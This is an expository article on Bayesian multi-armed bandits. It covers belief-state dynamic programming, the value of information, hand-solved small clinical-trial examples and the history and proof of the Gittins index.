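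In the actual trial, each treatment's success rate stays fixed. The Bayes-adaptive process draws each reward from the predictive distribution instead of using the true rates, which amounts to drawing new success rates from the current belief for every patient. It may therefore look like a model of a trial in which treatments become better or worse from day to day.

Qu and colleagues explain why the two descriptions agree. The posterior contains all the information in the past rewards about the hidden rates, so the predictive distribution gives the correct probability of the next reward, given the earlier ones. Multiplying these probabilities gives the correct probability of any sequence of rewards.

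Suppose two patients receive a treatment whose recovery rate is fixed but unknown, with a uniform prior. The chance that both recover is $\int_0^1 p^2\,dp = 1/3$. The belief process gives the same answer. The first patient recovers with probability 1/2, the belief then becomes Beta(2,1), and the second recovers with probability 2/3, so the chance that both recover is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Without the update, the result would be 1/4, because the second patient's rate would be drawn again from the original prior instead of being the same as the first's.

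The belief therefore evolves as a Markov chain under any policy that depends only on the belief, and one can simulate an entire trial without picking the true rates. The transition probabilities are averages over the belief, though, and someone who knew the rates would calculate different ones. If a treatment cures 90% of patients, its chance of success is 0.9 from the first patient on, although the doctor's forecast starts at 0.5. Similarly, $V_n(b)$ is the average result over all the rates the doctor considers possible, and it may be far from the expected result at the true rates.

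Van Hee also proves that the expected value of the next belief is the current belief. At Beta(3,1), the forecast for treatment 1 is 3/4. It rises to 4/5 after a success, which has probability 3/4, and falls to 3/5 after a failure, which has probability 1/4, so its expected value is still 3/4. Since a doctor cannot expect an observation to make a treatment look better, the benefit of the observation has to come from using it to choose later treatments.

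### Why the doctor need not randomise

Thompson's rule chooses treatments at random, and one might ask whether some random policy could beat every deterministic one. Write $Q_n(b,a)$ for the quantity in braces in the Bellman equation, the expected total from pulling arm $a$ now and acting optimally afterwards. A doctor who gives arm $a$ with probability $q_a$ can expect

$$\sum_a q_a\, Q_n(b,a) \;\le\; \max_a Q_n(b,a).$$

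The left side is an average weighted by the probabilities, so it cannot exceed the largest of the numbers being averaged. Working backwards from the last round, one can therefore replace every random choice with the best single arm without lowering the expected total, so a deterministic optimal policy exists. For the discounted case with finitely many arms, van Hee cites a 1965 theorem by the mathematician David Blackwell, under which always taking a maximising arm is optimal.

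As Jacko notes, a random mixture of actions is optimal only if every action in it is optimal. Thompson's rule is therefore suboptimal at any belief where it mixes arms whose values differ. A trial may still have good reasons to randomise, such as preventing staff from guessing the next treatment, but the sum of rewards does not include them.

The argument relies on averaging over a prior. Suppose a doctor has one patient and two treatments, one that cures everyone and one that cures nobody, but doesn't know which is which. If the doctor wants the best worst-case result, tossing a coin is better than simply picking a treatment, because the coin gives a 50% chance of a cure whichever treatment works. Under a prior, the treatment with the higher expected cure rate is always at least as good as the coin toss. Van Hee considers the Bayesian objective mathematically advantageous over the worst-case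 one because it allows the problem to be transformed into a Markov decision process with known transition probabilities.

### Where exploration comes from

Each pull contributes two terms to the Bellman equation. The first, $\mathbb{E}[\theta_a \mid b]$, is the expected reward of the current round, and the greedy policy considers nothing else. The second, $\mathbb{E}[V_{n-1}(b') \mid b,a]$, is the expected value of the later rounds. It depends on the arm only because different arms lead to different beliefs. The value of information of a pull is the amount by which it raises the value of the later rounds:

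$$I_{n-1}(b,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[V_{n-1}(b') \mid b,a\big] - V_{n-1}(b).$$

Since $V_{n-1}(b)$ is the same for every arm, the optimal policy pulls the arm whose posterior mean plus value of information is largest.

In the earlier example, treatment 1 cures exactly half of patients, while treatment 2 cures everyone with probability 0.4 and otherwise nobody. With two patients left, giving treatment 1 first yields 0.5 expected cures now and 0.5 later. Giving treatment 2 first yields only 0.4 now, but it reveals whether the treatment works and so raises the second patient's chance of recovery to 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Starting with treatment 2 therefore loses 0.1 expected cures on the first patient but gains 0.2 on the second.

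If the probability that treatment 2 works is $x$ instead of 0.4, a similar calculation for $n$ patients shows that the doctor should try it whenever $x > 1/(n+1)$. The threshold is 1/2 for one patient, 1/3 for two and just under 1% for a hundred. The doctor maximises expected cures without a separate rule for whether or how often to explore. The amount of experimentation follows from the number of patients who might benefit.

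The value of information is never negative. The intuitive reason is that the doctor could always ignore the result. The formal reason concerns the shape of $V_n$. For any fixed plan of action, the expected total is an average, over the belief, of what the plan earns at each possible set of rates, so it is linear in the belief. $V_n$ takes the best plan at each belief and is therefore a maximum of linear functions. In the example with two patients left, it is

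$$V_2(x) = \max\{\,1,\ \ 0.5 + 1.5x\,\}.$$

A maximum of linear functions is convex, meaning that its graph never bends downwards. Since the average of the possible next beliefs is the current belief, a convex function's average over them is at least its value at the current belief. The difference is the value of information.

The value of information is zero in the last round, when no patients remain to benefit. It is also zero when no possible result could improve a later choice. For example, if one treatment cures half of patients, there is no value in learning more about another whose cure rate certainly lies between 10% and 30%.

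Many bandit rules that do not solve the Bellman equation encourage exploration by a bonus instead. Cserna and colleagues describe the best-known kind, called UCB for "upper confidence bound". In their Bayesian version, it scores arm $i$ in round $t$ by

$$\text{posterior mean} + \sqrt{\frac{\alpha \log t}{T_i}},$$

where $T_i$ is the number of times the arm has been pulled and $\alpha$ is a constant that the designer picks. The bonus is large for neglected arms, as the value of information often is. But it does not depend on how many rounds are left, so the rule may choose an arm for its bonus even in the final round, when learning is useless.

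Cserna and colleagues give a small example in which a correct value function has to include learning. Ten pulls remain, and the beliefs about the two arms' success probabilities are Beta(2,3) and Beta(10,10). Always pulling the first arm earns 4 on average, and always pulling the second earns 5. The state is worth more than 5, because a plan that responds to results earns 5.01 on average. The plan starts with the first arm and switches permanently to the second if either of the first two pulls fails. If both succeed, it stays with the first arm for the remaining eight. The first pull earns 0.10 less on average than a pull of the second arm would, but the plan earns about 0.11 more over the other nine pulls.

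Cserna and colleagues also show how to convert one approach into the other. They take the bonus from an existing rule and construct a value function whose expected increase from a pull equals that bonus. They prove that looking one step ahead with this value function gives the same choices as the original rule. A bonus can therefore act as an assumption about the value of learning, whereas in the Bayes-optimal policy that value follows from the prior and the horizon.

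### Bandits as partially observable problems

Using a belief as a state is not peculiar to bandits. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the decision-maker cannot see the true state and receives only observations related to it. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, describe how the decision-maker keeps a belief $b(s)$ over the hidden states. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the new belief is

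$$b'(s') \;\propto\; \Omega(o \mid s', a) \sum_s P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s),$$

where $\Omega(o \mid s', a)$ is the probability of the observation if the hidden state is now $s'$, and the sign $\propto$ leaves out the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The sum accounts for how the hidden state may have moved, and $\Omega$ for what the observation shows.

A bandit is a POMDP in which the hidden state is the set $\theta$ of true mean rewards and the observation is the reward $r$. Because the hidden state never changes, the sum over previous states in the POMDP belief update reduces to the old belief, and the update becomes the usual form of Bayes' rule, $b'(\theta) \propto P(r \mid \theta_a)\, b(\theta)$.

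Suppose the farmer cannot see the soil's condition but can infer it from the harvest, which is 10 from fertile soil and 4 from exhausted soil. A harvest of 10 proves that the field was fertile when the farmer planted it. But the field has since become exhausted with probability 1/2, so the farmer is unsure again, whereas in the bandit with the all-or-nothing treatment, a single cure permanently removes the uncertainty about the treatment.

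Since the decision-maker can always compute the belief, a POMDP is equivalent to a fully observable Markov decision process whose states are beliefs. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues call it the belief-MDP, and the bandit's Bayes-adaptive process is an example. They caution that the reformulation brings no computational advantage, but it is conceptually useful because the known results and methods for Markov decision processes then apply to beliefs. A result specific to POMDPs also carries over, namely that with finitely many hidden states and a finite horizon, the value function consists of finitely many linear pieces, like the two pieces of $V_2(x)$ above.

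### From adaptive control to the Bayes-adaptive name

The general idea came from control engineering. Bellman and Kalaba distinguished three levels of uncertainty in *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes*, a RAND Corporation report they revised in February 1959. The effects of a decision may be certain, random with a known distribution, or random with a fixed but unknown distribution. They wrote that moving from the first level to the second already put them in the "ironical position of making precise what we mean by ignorance".

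They handled the third level by adding an "information pattern" to the physical state of the system. This was a distribution expressing what the controller knew so far. The controller would treat this estimate as the true distribution until it learned more, and a given rule would revise it after each observation. They wrote down the corresponding Bellman equation and cited Bellman's 1956 bandit paper as an earlier application of the technique.

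The equation's value function took a whole distribution as input, and Bellman and Kalaba saw no way to compute it directly. They therefore looked for cases in which a few numbers describe the distribution. In their example, a controller tries to keep a quantity close to zero while a disturbance adds either 0 or 1 at each step, with unknown probabilities. Given the prior, three numbers describe the state: the current value of the quantity, the number of ones so far and the number of zeros. Bellman and Kalaba recognised this as a case of sufficient statistics and noted the analytical advantages of a Beta prior.

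That example lacks the conflict between learning and immediate reward that is central to bandit problems, such as when a doctor can learn about a treatment only by giving it. The controller can work out each disturbance afterwards, whatever correction it applied, so its actions don't affect how much it learns.

*On adaptive control processes* (Bellman and Kalaba, 1959) followed in November and became the usual reference. A year later the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum developed a theory for systems in which the controller's actions do affect what it learns. He called it dual control because the controller has two tasks, which WordDisk's *Dual control theory* describes as controlling the system as well as current knowledge allows and experimenting with it to control it better in future. Feldbaum showed that dynamic programming solves the problem in principle, though often not in practice.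 The two tasks correspond to the two terms of the Bellman equation over beliefs, and a single action usually serves both to some degree.

Models with hidden states appeared at about the same time. Karl Johan Åström treated them in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965), which Ghavamzadeh and colleagues cite among the sources of the POMDP model. Van Hee writes that Shiryaev, Dynkin and Aoki also proposed the transformation to beliefs between 1964 and 1967, in models that allowed unobservable states.

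In 1967, J. J. Martin studied how to solve Markov decision processes with unknown transition probabilities by successive approximation. Even examples with two states and two actions took a great deal of computing. The idea that the posterior is sufficient came before a systematic proof. Van Hee credits Hinderer with the first such proof, in 1970, for countable sets of states and actions, and Rieder with extending it to much more general sets in 1972 and 1975.

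The idea later reached computer science. In *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems* (1996), Duff and Barto wrote that for anyone willing to be a Bayesian, the conflict between exploration and exploitation had "already been resolved, in principle", and they credited Bellman and Kalaba. They described the remaining computation as intractable in general. They called the combination of physical state and information pattern a "hyperstate", and observed that in a bandit problem it consists only of the information pattern.

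The name "Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process" is usually credited to Duff's doctoral dissertation, *Optimal learning* (2002), which has the phrase in its subtitle. Duff defined optimal learning as the behaviour that maximises expected total reward over an agent's entire interaction with an uncertain world, with the expectation taken over the environments the agent is likely to meet. For a bandit, this is the Bayes-optimal policy.

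The older terms are still used inconsistently. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues use "information state" as another name for the belief. Jacko uses "physical state" for the observed numbers of successes and failures, and "information state" for everything else that could affect a decision, such as the parameters of the prior or evidence from outside the trial. In Duff and Barto's terms, the same counts would be part of the information pattern, and a bandit would have no physical state. The optimal policy is the same whichever terms are used, because the prior and the counts together determine the belief. But Jacko's information state may stay constant throughout a trial, even though the belief changes with almost every patient.

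## A small bandit solved by hand

With only two or three patients, one can solve the Bellman equation over beliefs on paper. Suppose the doctor knows that an old treatment cures 55% of patients. A new treatment has no record, and its success rate $p$ has a Beta(1,1) prior. This is a one-armed bandit, which Lattimore and Szepesvári's *Bandit Algorithms* describes as a two-armed bandit in which one arm has a known, fixed payoff. The old treatment's payoff varies from patient to patient, but only its average of 0.55 affects the expected number of cures. The doctor learns nothing from giving it, so the state consists of the belief about the new treatment and the number of patients left.

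### Two patients

Backward induction starts with the last patient, who should get the treatment with the higher expected success rate. If the first patient received the new treatment and recovered, the belief is Beta(2,1), with mean 2/3, so the second patient should get it too. If the first patient did not recover, the belief is Beta(1,2), with mean 1/3, and the old treatment is better. Each outcome has probability 1/2, so starting with the new treatment is worth

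$$0.5 + 0.5 \times \tfrac23 + 0.5 \times 0.55 = 1.1083$$

expected cures. After the old treatment, the belief is still Beta(1,1), with mean 0.5, and the second patient should get the old treatment as well. Starting with it is therefore worth 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10. The greedy policy does exactly this, because 0.55 is more than 0.5.

Trying the new treatment on the first patient lowers that patient's chance of recovery by 0.05. A success, which has probability 1/2, raises the second patient's chance from 0.55 to 2/3. After a failure, the doctor can go back to the old treatment, so the second patient's chance stays at 0.55. The value of information is therefore 0.5 × (0.6667 − 0.55) = 0.0583, slightly more than the 0.05 lost on the first patient.

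The gain of 0.0083 is an average over very different cases. If the new treatment's true rate is $p$, trying it first yields $p + p^2 + 0.55(1-p)$ expected cures, which differs from 1.10 by

$$(p - 0.55)(1 + p).$$

This is positive only when the new treatment is better than the old one, which has a prior probability of just 45%. Trying the new treatment is still optimal because the plan gains 0.90 cures if the treatment always works and loses only 0.55 if it never does.

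A doctor who knew $p$ would use the better treatment for both patients. The new treatment is better with probability 0.45, and then by 0.225 on average, so knowing $p$ adds 0.45 × 0.225 = 0.10125 expected cures per patient. *Delightful Exploration* (2026) gives the general formula, $(1-v)^2/2$ for a uniform prior and an alternative worth $v$. The informed doctor expects 0.65125 cures per patient, or 1.3025 in total, so even the optimal policy has a Bayesian regret of 1.3025 − 1.1083 = 0.1942. Most of this, 0.1513, comes from the first patient, whom the doctor must treat before seeing any results.

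The textbook chapter *Exploration and Exploitation* works through the corresponding problem with two untested treatments, both with uniform priors. The optimal policy gives either treatment to the first patient, stays with it after a success and switches after a failure, for an expected total of 1.083 successes. The greedy policy does the same. The two treatments start with equal means and are equally informative, so the first choice involves no trade-off between immediate reward and information.

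### Thompson sampling with two patients

Thompson sampling draws a success rate from the belief about the new treatment and gives that treatment if the draw exceeds 0.55. Under Beta(1,1) this happens with probability 0.45. After a success the probability is $1 - 0.55^2 = 0.6975$, and after a failure it is $0.45^2 = 0.2025$. The expected number of cures for the second patient is therefore as follows:

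| First patient | Probability | Chance that the second gets the new treatment | Expected cures, second patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| New treatment, success | 0.225 | 0.6975 | 0.6975 × 2/3 + 0.3025 × 0.55 = 0.6314 |
| New treatment, failure | 0.225 | 0.2025 | 0.2025 × 1/3 + 0.7975 × 0.55 = 0.5061 |
| Old treatment | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.5275 |

Weighting the last column by the probabilities gives 0.5461. The first patient is cured with probability 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.5275, so the expected total is 1.0736 cures. This is less than the greedy policy's 1.10, although the greedy policy never experiments.

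Thompson sampling falls short of the optimum by 0.0348. Of this, 0.0046 comes from sometimes giving the first patient the old treatment, and 0.0302 comes from randomising the second patient's treatment, when no later patient can benefit from the result.

### Three patients

With three patients, the beliefs that can follow from giving the new treatment form a tree:

```
Beta(1,1)
├── success, 1/2: Beta(2,1)
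│   ├── success, 2/3: Beta(3,1)
│   └── failure, 1/3: Beta(2,2)
└── failure, 1/2: Beta(1,2)
    ├── success, 1/3: Beta(2,2)
    └── failure, 2/3: Beta(1,3)
```

Giving the old treatment uses up a patient but leaves the doctor at the same point in the tree. The doctor can therefore be at Beta(1,1) with three, two or one patients left, and these are separate states. The table lists all ten states in the order they are solved. The middle columns give the expected number of cures among the remaining patients if the doctor gives the next one the new or the old treatment and chooses optimally afterwards.

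| Patients left | Belief | New treatment now | Old treatment now | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(3,1) | 0.7500 | 0.5500 | new |
| 1 | Beta(2,1) | 0.6667 | 0.5500 | new |
| 1 | Beta(2,2) | 0.5000 | 0.5500 | old |
| 1 | Beta(1,1) | 0.5000 | 0.5500 | old |
| 1 | Beta(1,2) | 0.3333 | 0.5500 | old |
| 1 | Beta(1,3) | 0.2500 | 0.5500 | old |
| 2 | Beta(2,1) | 1.3500 | 1.2167 | new |
| 2 | Beta(1,1) | 1.1083 | 1.1000 | new |
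| 2 | Beta(1,2) | 0.8833 | 1.1000 | old |
| 3 | Beta(1,1) | 1.7250 | 1.6583 | new |

For example, take Beta(2,1) with two patients left. The new treatment cures the next patient with probability 2/3. A success leads to Beta(3,1), worth 0.75 with one patient left, and a failure leads to Beta(2,2), where the old treatment is worth 0.55. The total is

$$\tfrac23 + \tfrac23 \times 0.75 + \tfrac13 \times 0.55 = 1.35.$$

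At the start, the new treatment has an expected value of 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.35 + 0.5 × 1.10 = 1.725. Starting with the old treatment only postpones the experiment by one patient, and its expected value is 0.55 plus the two-patient value of 1.1083, or 1.6583. The greedy policy never experiments and has an expected value of 1.65.

The optimal policy gives the new treatment until it first fails and then uses the old one for everyone else. One can check its value by going forwards through the tree:

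- With probability 1/2, the first patient is not cured, and the other two get the old treatment, for 1.10 expected cures.
- With probability 1/6, the first patient is cured and the second is not, for 1 + 0.55 = 1.55.
- With probability 1/3, the first two are cured and the third also gets the new treatment, for 2 + 0.75 = 2.75.

The average is again 1.725.

The first experiment still sacrifices 0.05 expected cures, but its value of information has doubled from 0.0583 to 0.1167. This is the expected number of cures among the next two patients after the experiment, (1.35 + 1.10)/2 = 1.225, minus the 1.1083 expected without it. After a failure, the expected number falls to 1.10 because a second experiment is no longer worthwhile, but the rise to 1.35 after a success more than makes up for this.

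### How good must the old treatment be?

The doctor's first choice depends on the old treatment's success rate, $\lambda$. With one patient left, the two treatments tie at $\lambda = 1/2$. With two left, and $\lambda$ between 1/2 and 2/3, the new treatment is worth $\tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}$ and the old one $2\lambda$, so they tie at

$$\lambda = \tfrac59 \approx 0.556.$$

The old treatment's cure rate of 0.55 is just below this value, which is why experimenting gained so little in the two-patient case. If the rate were 0.56, the greedy policy would be optimal for two patients.

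With three left, the doctor near the tie continues with the new treatment only until its first failure. The equation is then $\tfrac{13}{12} + \tfrac{7\lambda}{6} = 3\lambda$, with the solution

$$\lambda = \tfrac{13}{22} \approx 0.591.$$

*Computing a classic index for finite-horizon bandits* (Niño-Mora, 2011) gives another way to calculate these break-even rates. Every rule for using the new treatment at least once and then stopping, within the number of patients left, has a ratio of expected successes to expected patients treated. The break-even rate is the largest of these ratios.

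For two patients, the best rule is to stop after a failure. Under this rule, the doctor gives the new treatment to 1.5 patients and cures 5/6 of a patient on average, so the ratio of expected cures to expected treatments is (5/6)/1.5 = 5/9. For three patients, the same rule gives averages of 11/6 treatments and 13/12 cures, a ratio of 13/22. Both ratios are above the prior mean of 1/2 because the doctor uses the treatment longer when the results are promising.

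This also explains why the break-even rate cannot fall as the horizon grows. Every stopping rule available with two patients is also available with three, so the extra patient adds options without removing any. In this example, the rate rises with each added patient because the doctor can keep using a successful treatment for longer.

| Patients left | Break-even rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 = 0.500 |
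| 2 | 5/9 ≈ 0.556 |
| 3 | 13/22 ≈ 0.591 |
| 4 | 77/125 = 0.616 |
| 5 | 89/140 ≈ 0.636 |
| 40 | 0.811 |
| 80 | 0.856 |

The last two rates come from Villar and colleagues. With 80 patients left, the doctor should try the untested treatment even if the old one cures 85% of patients. Without discounting, the break-even rate approaches 1 as the horizon grows, because a uniform prior always leaves some chance that the new treatment is better. With geometric discounting, it levels off below 1, at the Gittins index.

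The break-even rate depends on how much the doctor already knows as well as on the mean. Suppose the new treatment has had one earlier success and one failure, so the belief is Beta(2,2). Its mean is still 1/2, but with two patients left the break-even rate is 8/15, or about 0.533, instead of 0.556. A doctor whose old treatment cures 55% should therefore try a treatment with belief Beta(1,1) but not one with belief Beta(2,2). *Structural Properties of Bayesian Bandits with Exponential Family Distributions* (Yu, 2011) proves that, for Beta priors with a given mean, the break-even rate never rises as the prior becomes more concentrated. It also proves that if the first choice is a tie and the new treatment then fails on its first patient, the old treatment is optimal for everyone who follows.

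### Longer horizons

With two patients, the optimal policy improves on the greedy one by less than 1%, and Thompson sampling does worse than both. This ranking does not last. Carrying the same calculations to four patients gives the following expected numbers of cures:

| Patients | Optimal | Greedy | Thompson sampling | Knowing $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.528 | 0.651 |
| 2 | 1.108 | 1.100 | 1.074 | 1.303 |
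| 3 | 1.725 | 1.650 | 1.634 | 1.954 |
| 4 | 2.342 | 2.200 | 2.206 | 2.605 |

Thompson sampling overtakes the greedy policy at the fourth patient. The greedy policy never tries the new treatment, however many patients there are, so it loses 0.101 expected cures per patient compared with a doctor who knows $p$, or about 10 cures over 100 patients. Thompson sampling always has some chance of trying the new treatment, so the doctor eventually learns which treatment is better and the average loss per patient shrinks towards zero.

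A simple experiment can recover most of the greedy policy's loss. If the doctor gives the new treatment to the first 8 of 100 patients, and the other 92 whichever treatment then has the higher expected success rate, the expected number of cures is 62.8, compared with 55 under the greedy policy and 65.1 for a doctor who knew $p$. The optimal policy does at least as well as the 8-patient experiment, because it can respond to each result as it arrives.

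Cheng and Berry (1995), in *Optimal Designs for Clinical Trials in Stages*, studied experiments of this kind, in which the doctor sees results only at the end of each stage. With two stages and $N$ patients, they found that the best length for the first stage grows roughly as $\sqrt N$ under a Beta prior. For a uniform prior and 100 patients, they calculated a best first stage of 9 patients if the old treatment cures 50%, and 7 if it cures 60%. As $N$ grows, the expected number of cures per patient approaches what a doctor who knew $p$ would achieve (0.651 in the example), because the first stage becomes long enough to show which treatment is better while taking up a shrinking share of the patients.

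Jacko warns more generally that comparing bandit policies at the small horizons common in academic papers can lead to different conclusions than comparing them at the moderate horizons typical in practice. The example also puts the greedy policy at an unusual disadvantage, because the old treatment's results can never lead the doctor to reconsider. When both treatments are unknown, a few failures can make a greedy doctor switch. In simulations of 148 patients and two untested treatments with true cure rates of 30% and 50%, Villar and colleagues found that the greedy policy averaged 67.8 cures, compared with 64.9 for a modified Thompson sampling that randomised more evenly early in the trial. The greedy policy's results also varied more, with a standard deviation of 12.0 cures compared with 6.6.

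## The Gittins index, 1974 to today

When one treatment has a known cure rate, the doctor only has to compare that rate with the break-even rate of the untested treatment. With several untested treatments, the state is the belief about all of them together, and the number of states grows very fast. For three treatments with uniform priors and a discount factor of 0.9, Villar and colleagues look at least 100 patients ahead to get four-figure accuracy. By their formula, this takes about 1.1 billion evaluations of the value function.

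John Gittins and D. M. Jones found a way around this, which they presented in Budapest in 1972 and published in 1974. Under geometric discounting, the doctor can compute one number for each treatment from the belief about that treatment alone, then give the treatment with the largest number. In the same example, this takes 4,851 evaluations. Adding a fourth treatment with a Beta prior of the same kind requires no more evaluations, because all the treatments can share one table. Villar and colleagues note that doctors can also add new treatments partway through a trial.

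Few people had expected such a solution. In *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, Weber repeats Peter Whittle's story of one eminent colleague asking another how he would react if told the problem had been solved. The other replies that it is "not of such a nature that it can be solved".

Gittins and Jones used the name "dynamic allocation index", but most people now say "Gittins index". Their 1979 paper, *A Dynamic Allocation Index for the Discounted Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, described how to calculate it. Gittins's *Bandit Processes and Dynamic Allocation Indices*, published the same year, gave a unified account of bandit, job scheduling and search problems.

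### Two definitions of the index

Suppose we can choose in each round between an arm with belief $b$ and a known arm that always pays $\lambda$. The Gittins index $G(b)$ is the value of $\lambda$ at which starting with the uncertain arm is as good as using the known arm forever. If $\lambda$ is lower than this, it is better to start with the uncertain arm. The index is the break-even rate from the two- and three-patient examples, but with geometric discounting instead of a fixed number of patients.

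Consider again the treatment that cures everyone with probability 0.4 and otherwise cures nobody, and let $\gamma = 0.9$. A known treatment with cure rate $\lambda$ is worth $10\lambda$ discounted cures. Trying the uncertain treatment first, and going back to the known one if it fails, is worth

$$0.4 \times 10 + 0.6 \times 0.9 \times 10\lambda = 4 + 5.4\lambda .$$

The two are equal at $\lambda = 4/4.6 \approx 0.87$. The uncertain treatment has an expected cure rate of 40%, but the doctor should try it unless the known treatment cures more than 87% of patients.

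The other definition has no known arm in it. It adds discounting to the earlier ratio of expected successes to expected patients treated. Let $r_t$ be the reward from the arm's pull in round $t$, and let $\tau$ be a stopping time, which is a rule for when to stop pulling that uses only the results so far. Then

$$G(b) = \sup_{\tau \ge 1} \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \gamma^t r_t \mid b\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \gamma^t \mid b\big]} .$$

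In the example, the best rule is to stop after a failure. It gives 4 discounted cures in 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6 discounted pulls, and the ratio is again 0.87.

To see why the definitions agree, suppose the doctor pulls the uncertain arm until $\tau$ and then uses the known arm forever. As in the 1956 problem with one known rate, there is no reason to switch back. Using the known arm from the start gives the same rewards after $\tau$, so only the rounds before $\tau$ matter. In those rounds the uncertain arm is at least as good if

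$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \gamma^t r_t\Big] \;\ge\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \gamma^t\Big].$$

The largest $\lambda$ for which some stopping rule satisfies this is the largest ratio.

### Index values for Beta beliefs

Weber gives a table of indices for success-or-failure rewards at $\gamma = 0.9$. These are the entries for the smallest Beta parameters:

| Belief | $a=1$ | $a=2$ | $a=3$ | $a=4$ |
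|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta($a$,1) | 0.7029 | 0.8001 | 0.8452 | 0.8723 |
| Beta($a$,2) | 0.5001 | 0.6346 | 0.7072 | 0.7539 |
| Beta($a$,3) | 0.3796 | 0.5163 | 0.6010 | 0.6579 |
| Beta($a$,4) | 0.3021 | 0.4342 | 0.5184 | 0.5809 |

A completely untested treatment, with belief Beta(1,1), has a mean of 0.5 and an index of 0.7029. Most of the excess comes from a very simple rule, which is to use the treatment until it first fails. Under a uniform prior, the first $t$ patients all recover with probability $1/(t+1)$. The rule therefore gives

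$$\frac{\sum_{t\ge 0} 0.9^t/(t+2)}{\sum_{t\ge 0} 0.9^t/(t+1)} = \frac{1.732}{2.558} \approx 0.677 .$$

As with the finite-horizon ratios, it exceeds the mean because good treatments stay in use longer.

The best rule stops when the index first falls below its starting value of 0.7029. The table gives the indices for the first steps. If the first patient recovers and the second does not, the belief is Beta(2,2), with an index of 0.6346, and the doctor should stop. If the failure comes after two recoveries, the belief is Beta(3,2), with an index of 0.7072, and the doctor should continue. Tolerating some failures raises the ratio from 0.677 to 0.7029.

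The index's excess over the mean shrinks as evidence accumulates. Beta(2,2), Beta(4,4) and Beta(8,8) all have mean 0.5, but their indices are 0.6346, 0.5809 and 0.5454. A treatment with a lower mean can therefore have the higher index. Beta(3,4) has mean 0.429 and index 0.5184, while Beta(7,8) has mean 0.467 and index 0.5144, so the doctor should give the less tested treatment. The excess grows with the discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.99$, Villar and colleagues calculate an index of 0.8699 for Beta(1,1) and 0.7844 for Beta(2,2).

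### Why pulling the arm with the largest index is optimal

The index is defined to give the right choice between an uncertain arm and a known one. It also gives the right choice among several uncertain arms, but this theorem is much less obvious. Weber lists more than twenty works from 1979 to 2003 that prove it again or reformulate it. *On the Gittins Index for Multiarmed Bandits* (Weber, 1992) gives one of the easiest proofs to follow.

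Suppose a gambler must pay a fee for every pull of an arm and may stop at any time. The arm's Gittins index is the highest fee at which one more pull is still worthwhile, and at that fee the gambler can at best break even. When bad results lower the index below the fee, the gambler would rather quit. Suppose the casino then lowers the fee to the new index, so that it is just worthwhile to go on, and never raises the fee again. Weber calls this fee the prevailing charge, and it equals the lowest index the arm has had so far.

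Now let there be several arms, each with its own prevailing charge. The proof has three steps.

1. *No policy makes an expected profit.* On a single arm, this is true because every reduction only brings the fee down to the break-even level. With several arms, the gambler can also leave an arm and return to it later, but this doesn't help. The arms are independent, so results on other arms say nothing about when to leave this one. An idle arm does not change, so the gambler comes back to the same belief and the same fee. Finally, because discounting is geometric, a pause of $k$ rounds multiplies all later rewards and fees on the arm by $\gamma^k$. This has the same effect on expected profit as quitting the arm for good with probability $1-\gamma^k$, and quitting cannot produce a profit either.

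2. *Paying the largest available charge each time maximises the total paid.* The charges on each arm form a sequence that never rises. Because the arms are independent and do not change while idle, the gambler's choices affect only the order in which the sequences are merged. In Weber's example, one arm has charges 10, 10, 9, 5, 5, 3 and the other has 20, 15, 7, 4, 2, 2. Always paying the larger gives 20, 15, 10, 10, 9, 7, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 2. Earlier payments have more weight, so no other order has a larger discounted sum.

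3. *The index policy breaks even.* An arm's charge stays constant until its index falls below it. A gambler who always pulls the arm with the largest index therefore leaves an arm only when its charge has just dropped, never partway through a stretch at one fee. Over each complete stretch, expected rewards equal expected fees.

Let $R_\pi$ and $F_\pi$ be the expected discounted rewards and fees under any policy $\pi$, and let $*$ stand for the index policy. The three steps give

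$$R_\pi \;\le\; F_\pi \;\le\; F_* \;=\; R_* .$$

No policy collects more reward than the index policy. The fees were used only in the proof, and a doctor who pays none collects the same rewards.

The theorem implies that whether one arm is a better choice than another never depends on which other arms are available. Lecture slides by Kleinberg show that this independence also implies the theorem. Suppose the independence holds and we add an arm with a known payoff between the largest and second-largest indices. The arm with the largest index is better than the known arm, which is better than all the others, so the optimal policy must choose the arm with the largest index. By independence, it must make the same choice without the known arm. Kleinberg finds it remarkable that the independence had no direct proof, since it seems much more natural than the index theorem.

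### Computing the index

Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, set out to correct the common belief that the index is too hard to compute. The method follows the definition with a known arm:

1. Find a lower and an upper bound for the index.
2. Set $\lambda$ to the midpoint and solve the problem of choosing between the uncertain arm and a known arm that pays $\lambda$.
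3. If the uncertain arm is the better start, the index is above $\lambda$, and otherwise it is at most $\lambda$. Keep that half of the interval and repeat.

The lower bound comes from allowing the doctor to learn only from the next pull, and the upper bound from assuming that the next pull reveals the arm's true rate. For Beta(1,1) and $\gamma = 0.9$, these bounds are about 0.636 and 0.760, and halving the interval between them eleven times locates the index to within 0.0001.

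Working backwards to solve the problem in step 2 requires a last round, so Edwards cuts the problem off after $N$ pulls and assumes that the doctor learns nothing more. The error is small because the doctor has a good estimate of the success rate of any arm still in use after $N$ pulls, and discounting shrinks whatever error remains. With $N = 200$, there are 20,301 states. Edwards computed the indices of 5,151 Beta beliefs to an accuracy of 0.0001 in just over four minutes on one processor.

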